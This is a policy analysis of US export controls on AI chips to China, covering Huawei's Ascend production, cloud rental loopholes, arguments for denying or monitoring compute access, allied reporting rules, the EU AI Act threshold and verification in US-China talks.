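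At half an H100 each, 1.5 million chips would equal about 750,000 H100s. David Feith gave a lower estimate in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He put Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 217,000 to 560,000 H100s by Somala and Bye's ratios. The bottom of that range looks too low. It corresponds to about 430,000 Ascend 950s in a year, but AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026 alone. Both figures could be right only if most of the chips IDC counted were much slower than the Ascend 950.

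Even the low estimate is enough for a frontier-scale run. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 65,000 Ascend 950s, twice as many chips as with H100s. On Somala and Bye's figures, that is around 4% of Huawei's output for the year. If Huawei's chips ran at only 20% utilisation, the developer would need 130,000 of them, or 9% of output. The shortage limits how many Chinese developers can train at this scale, but it would not stop one with the government's support.

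Connecting so many chips is harder than buying them. Huawei plans systems that join 8,192 chips, so a cluster of 65,000 would need eight of them. Somala and Bye point out that chips in such a system communicate more slowly the further apart they are. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

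Chinese developers have nonetheless begun training models on Chinese chips. Also in June, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) listed five models trained on these chips and described a growing number of labs trying to move the earlier phases of training onto them. Those phases, in which a model learns from most of its data, generally take the most compute.

The clearest example, from November, is Xing4.1-Preview. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, reports that the state-owned carrier trained it on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, less than half as many as V3. If each chip had half the speed of an H100 and ran at 20% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, nearly twice as many as were used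 to train V3. The model is good evidence that a Chinese company can train a large model without American hardware, but it does not match the best American models in scale.

DeepSeek may train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarises a Chinese newspaper report of this plan. The newspaper relied on unnamed people in the industry, and the plan could change if the chips prove unreliable.

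Foreign governments still have some influence over how many chips Huawei can make. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Memory is another bottleneck. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company yet makes large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Huawei ships its own version of this memory but has not said who makes it. If outsiders can't trace the memory in a Huawei chip, they are very unlikely to be able to trace the chip to a particular data centre.

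A four-year lag also gives less protection than it seems to. At the slowest rate among the estimates Barnett collected, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, or to about an eightieth over four years. Huawei could stay four years behind Nvidia and still supply enough compute for models that worry governments today.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market is shrinking. The company supplied 34% of the AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei supplied 28%, according to IDC figures in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's sales records and location software can't help locate the other 66%.

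### Rental inside the United States

The US government has the most power over chips on its own soil, but its export rules barely apply to them. Tan explains that selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company's parent is foreign, so BIS has few tools for controlling who uses the chip remotely. A Chinese developer can therefore rent chips in Virginia or, as Nanos and colleagues note, build its own data centre there, and it can usually take the trained weights to China without a licence.

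The US Bureau of Industry and Security has been trying for 15 years to clarify how export controls apply to cloud computing, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Until the Senate passes that Act, the government would probably have to rely on the president's emergency powers over dealings with foreigners to restrict cloud access, as the Commerce Department did for its unfinished cloud rule of 2024.

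The known cases of Chinese customers on American clouds are small. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through an intermediary on Amazon servers with A100 and H100 chips, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that would pay for about ten H100s for a month. Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute, considered a slightly smaller purchase for its language model GeoGPT but did not go ahead. Amazon has data centres in many countries, so these cases don't show that Chinese developers were using chips in the United States.

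Nobody outside the cloud companies has a reliable total for Chinese rentals of cloud compute. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that these rentals come to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The upper figure includes almost all the compute available for commercial rent, even chips rented to non-Chinese customers. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true total is probably close to it. The lower figure is equivalent to about 295,000 B200s, which is compatible with the evidence on offshore leases. As far as King knew in May 2026, cloud providers did not share their figures with the US government.

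Tan warned that month that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. The November rule restricted only foreign data centres. Renting in the United States could even help compute oversight, because American courts and officials can demand records from an American provider. But the rule does not require those providers to report anything about chips in the United States.

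Intelligence agencies could fill part of this gap by surveilling American clouds, but they would have to choose a target first. They might watch ByteDance closely and miss a front company registered in Delaware.

### The argument for denying access

The simplest argument for a ban is that refusing to sell a customer a chip makes no sense if the same customer can rent it. Tan reports that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips for work on automated targeting. An autonomous weapon or a battlefield system may need a chip nearby, but rented chips are good enough for training a frontier model or analysing intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of models trained this way.

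Commercial developers made most of the large rentals that journalists have described, so the military argument depends on what others might later do with a general-purpose model. The evidence that Chinese developers are short of compute is better. Feith cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave his own new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power. A founder has some reason to blame a shortage for a disappointing product, but the complaint is convincing because so many companies make it.

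The effect of rented chips on the shortage depends on how much compute China has at home. King estimates that rentals could raise China's total by more than 60%. But *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Rentals of 670,000 H100-equivalents would be only 24% of that.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by a research firm on 2 December 2026, modelled two policies. Under one, Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers. Under the other, Washington enforces limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales to China. The measure is how many times more compute the United States has than Chinese companies can use:

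| | Chinese rentals through American clouds | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US advantage in 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a bigger advantage in every case, although some of the difference comes from ending smuggling and H200 sales. By 2030, China's own chip production matters as much as American policy. The United States would be no worse off if it allowed rentals and Chinese production grew slowly than if it banned rentals and Chinese production grew quickly.

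Rhodium Group also describes a newer argument for denying China compute, which it associates with Anthropic and many in Washington who favour tough controls. They think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, giving whoever first develops such systems a large lead. If that process is also dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too. Denying China compute is one way to slow it down without its agreement.

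Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, which also needs sustained investment at home. A delay could still be very valuable if the next two or three years prove decisive.

### The argument for keeping rentals under watch

Egan and Heim saw an advantage in monitored rental in 2023: a provider can cut a customer off at any time. In a piece about the cloud rule that Commerce drafted in 2024, ChinaTalk argued that the cloud also lets a government treat users differently, whereas a sales ban has to cover a whole country. Washington loses both advantages if the customer moves to Huawei chips in China.

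Tan adds that Washington can use the threat of a cut-off only once. It can save the threat for a crisis while Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, but carrying it out would give them a strong reason not to depend on those chips again.

Defenders of open access can fairly say that monitoring offshore cloud rentals could work, but they have few examples of it working. For years the United States allowed these rentals without monitoring them, and Stanciuc reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping them in August 2026.

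The claim that a ban pushes training onto Chinese chips is also weaker in the short term, because Huawei is short of memory and advanced manufacturing and can't make many more chips to meet extra demand. A developer that lost 15,000 rented B200s would need about 68,000 Ascend 950s to replace them, nearly 5% of Huawei's output for the year. It would have to outbid companies that wanted those chips for inference, so some of the displaced training would not happen.

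The claim that a rental ban would help Huawei is more convincing over the long term, because a guaranteed market would help the company pay for new factories. But Beijing is already pressing Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and Rhodium Group expects it to continue whatever Washington does, so a ban would strengthen an existing policy.

Restricting remote access could also lead China to retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China responded by limiting rare earth exports, then suspended the limits under a one-year truce. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. China could use that leverage again, and its commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures.

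Foreign data centres might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, as critics of the diffusion rule warned. The US government would then be unable to monitor those data centres' other customers either. Tan thinks this won't happen soon, because China has too few chips to export.

The choice depends a good deal on timing. The case for denying Chinese developers access to foreign chips is strong if a government mainly wants to hold back Chinese AI until about 2028, because Huawei can't replace the lost supply by then. But a government that wants to track powerful training into the 2030s has more reason to keep those developers on chips that others can monitor.

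Tan suggests a middle course. Providers would strictly check companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and any customer's use of more than a set amount of compute would trigger an audit. BIS would examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. This would spare BIS a lot of work, and Tan cites GAO's findings that the agency is already stretched. It would also let through more mid-sized runs than the November rule does.

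### Rules shared with other governments

Some of the gaps exist only because the United States is acting alone. Taiwan, for example, could ask every buyer of AI chips made there to name the final user, and share the answers with its partners. That would cover the French company, whose order BIS never sees. If Japan, Malaysia and Singapore also required data centres to report their tenants and pooled the records, officials could add up ten small leases that no single provider would find suspicious.

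A large part of the market may already be under American jurisdiction. King estimates that companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, and that cloud providers based in the United States account for around 16 million of them. The 16 million seems to include some unidentified buyers, so the American share may be smaller. Even so, a rule requiring American providers to report on all their sites would probably cover more chips than any other country's rule could.

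Partners would want something in return. If host countries had to report foreign tenants in Johor, they could reasonably expect the United States to report those in Virginia, which Washington does not require today. Taiwan would also risk delays to its most valuable exports. None of these measures would identify users of diverted or Huawei chips inside China.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based and whatever chips they use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

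Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about nine days. A Chinese developer that wanted European customers would have to report a model trained with that much compute, even if the training took place on Huawei chips in Shenzhen, which no American rule covers. A model like V3, at about a third of the threshold, would not trigger the presumption.

The Commission depends on the developer to report honestly, and it can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre. It can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model, which matters to a business with European sales. A military laboratory that never offers its model in Europe has no duty to report and no European sales to lose. The Commission also has no general duty to pass the information it receives under the Act to the US government.

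### Verification and the US-China talks

Only an agreement with China would let foreign inspectors check training on chips inside the country. Researchers have designed ways to do this with network taps and power sensors, but the inspectors would first need to know where the chips were.

Finding every cluster would be very difficult. China Telecom's cluster of 8,192 chips uses about 0.5% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of that output, 15,000 chips would be missing, almost enough for two clusters of that size. Inspectors could also use other evidence, such as power use and satellite images, but a cluster this small is easy to overlook among ordinary data centres.

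Smuggled chips also create a diplomatic problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. A complete Chinese declaration of chips would have to include these, but Chinese companies would be unlikely to declare them if the United States could use the list to prosecute their suppliers. The two governments would probably need to agree on an amnesty first. China would also expect to inspect American data centres, and American companies would resist this to protect their trade secrets.

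The talks of autumn 2026 did not get this far. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, days after BIS filed its remote-access rule. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

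Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither side's written statements included this. None of these reported commitments covers counting chips, renting compute or inspecting training runs.

The dialogue could cover those subjects later, perhaps starting with each side declaring its largest data centres. Rhodium Group expects American policy to remain between its two scenarios, partly because of fears of Chinese retaliation. The incident channel might be useful sooner, but it is meant for reporting things that have gone wrong, so neither government would have a reason to use it for a training run that goes to plan.
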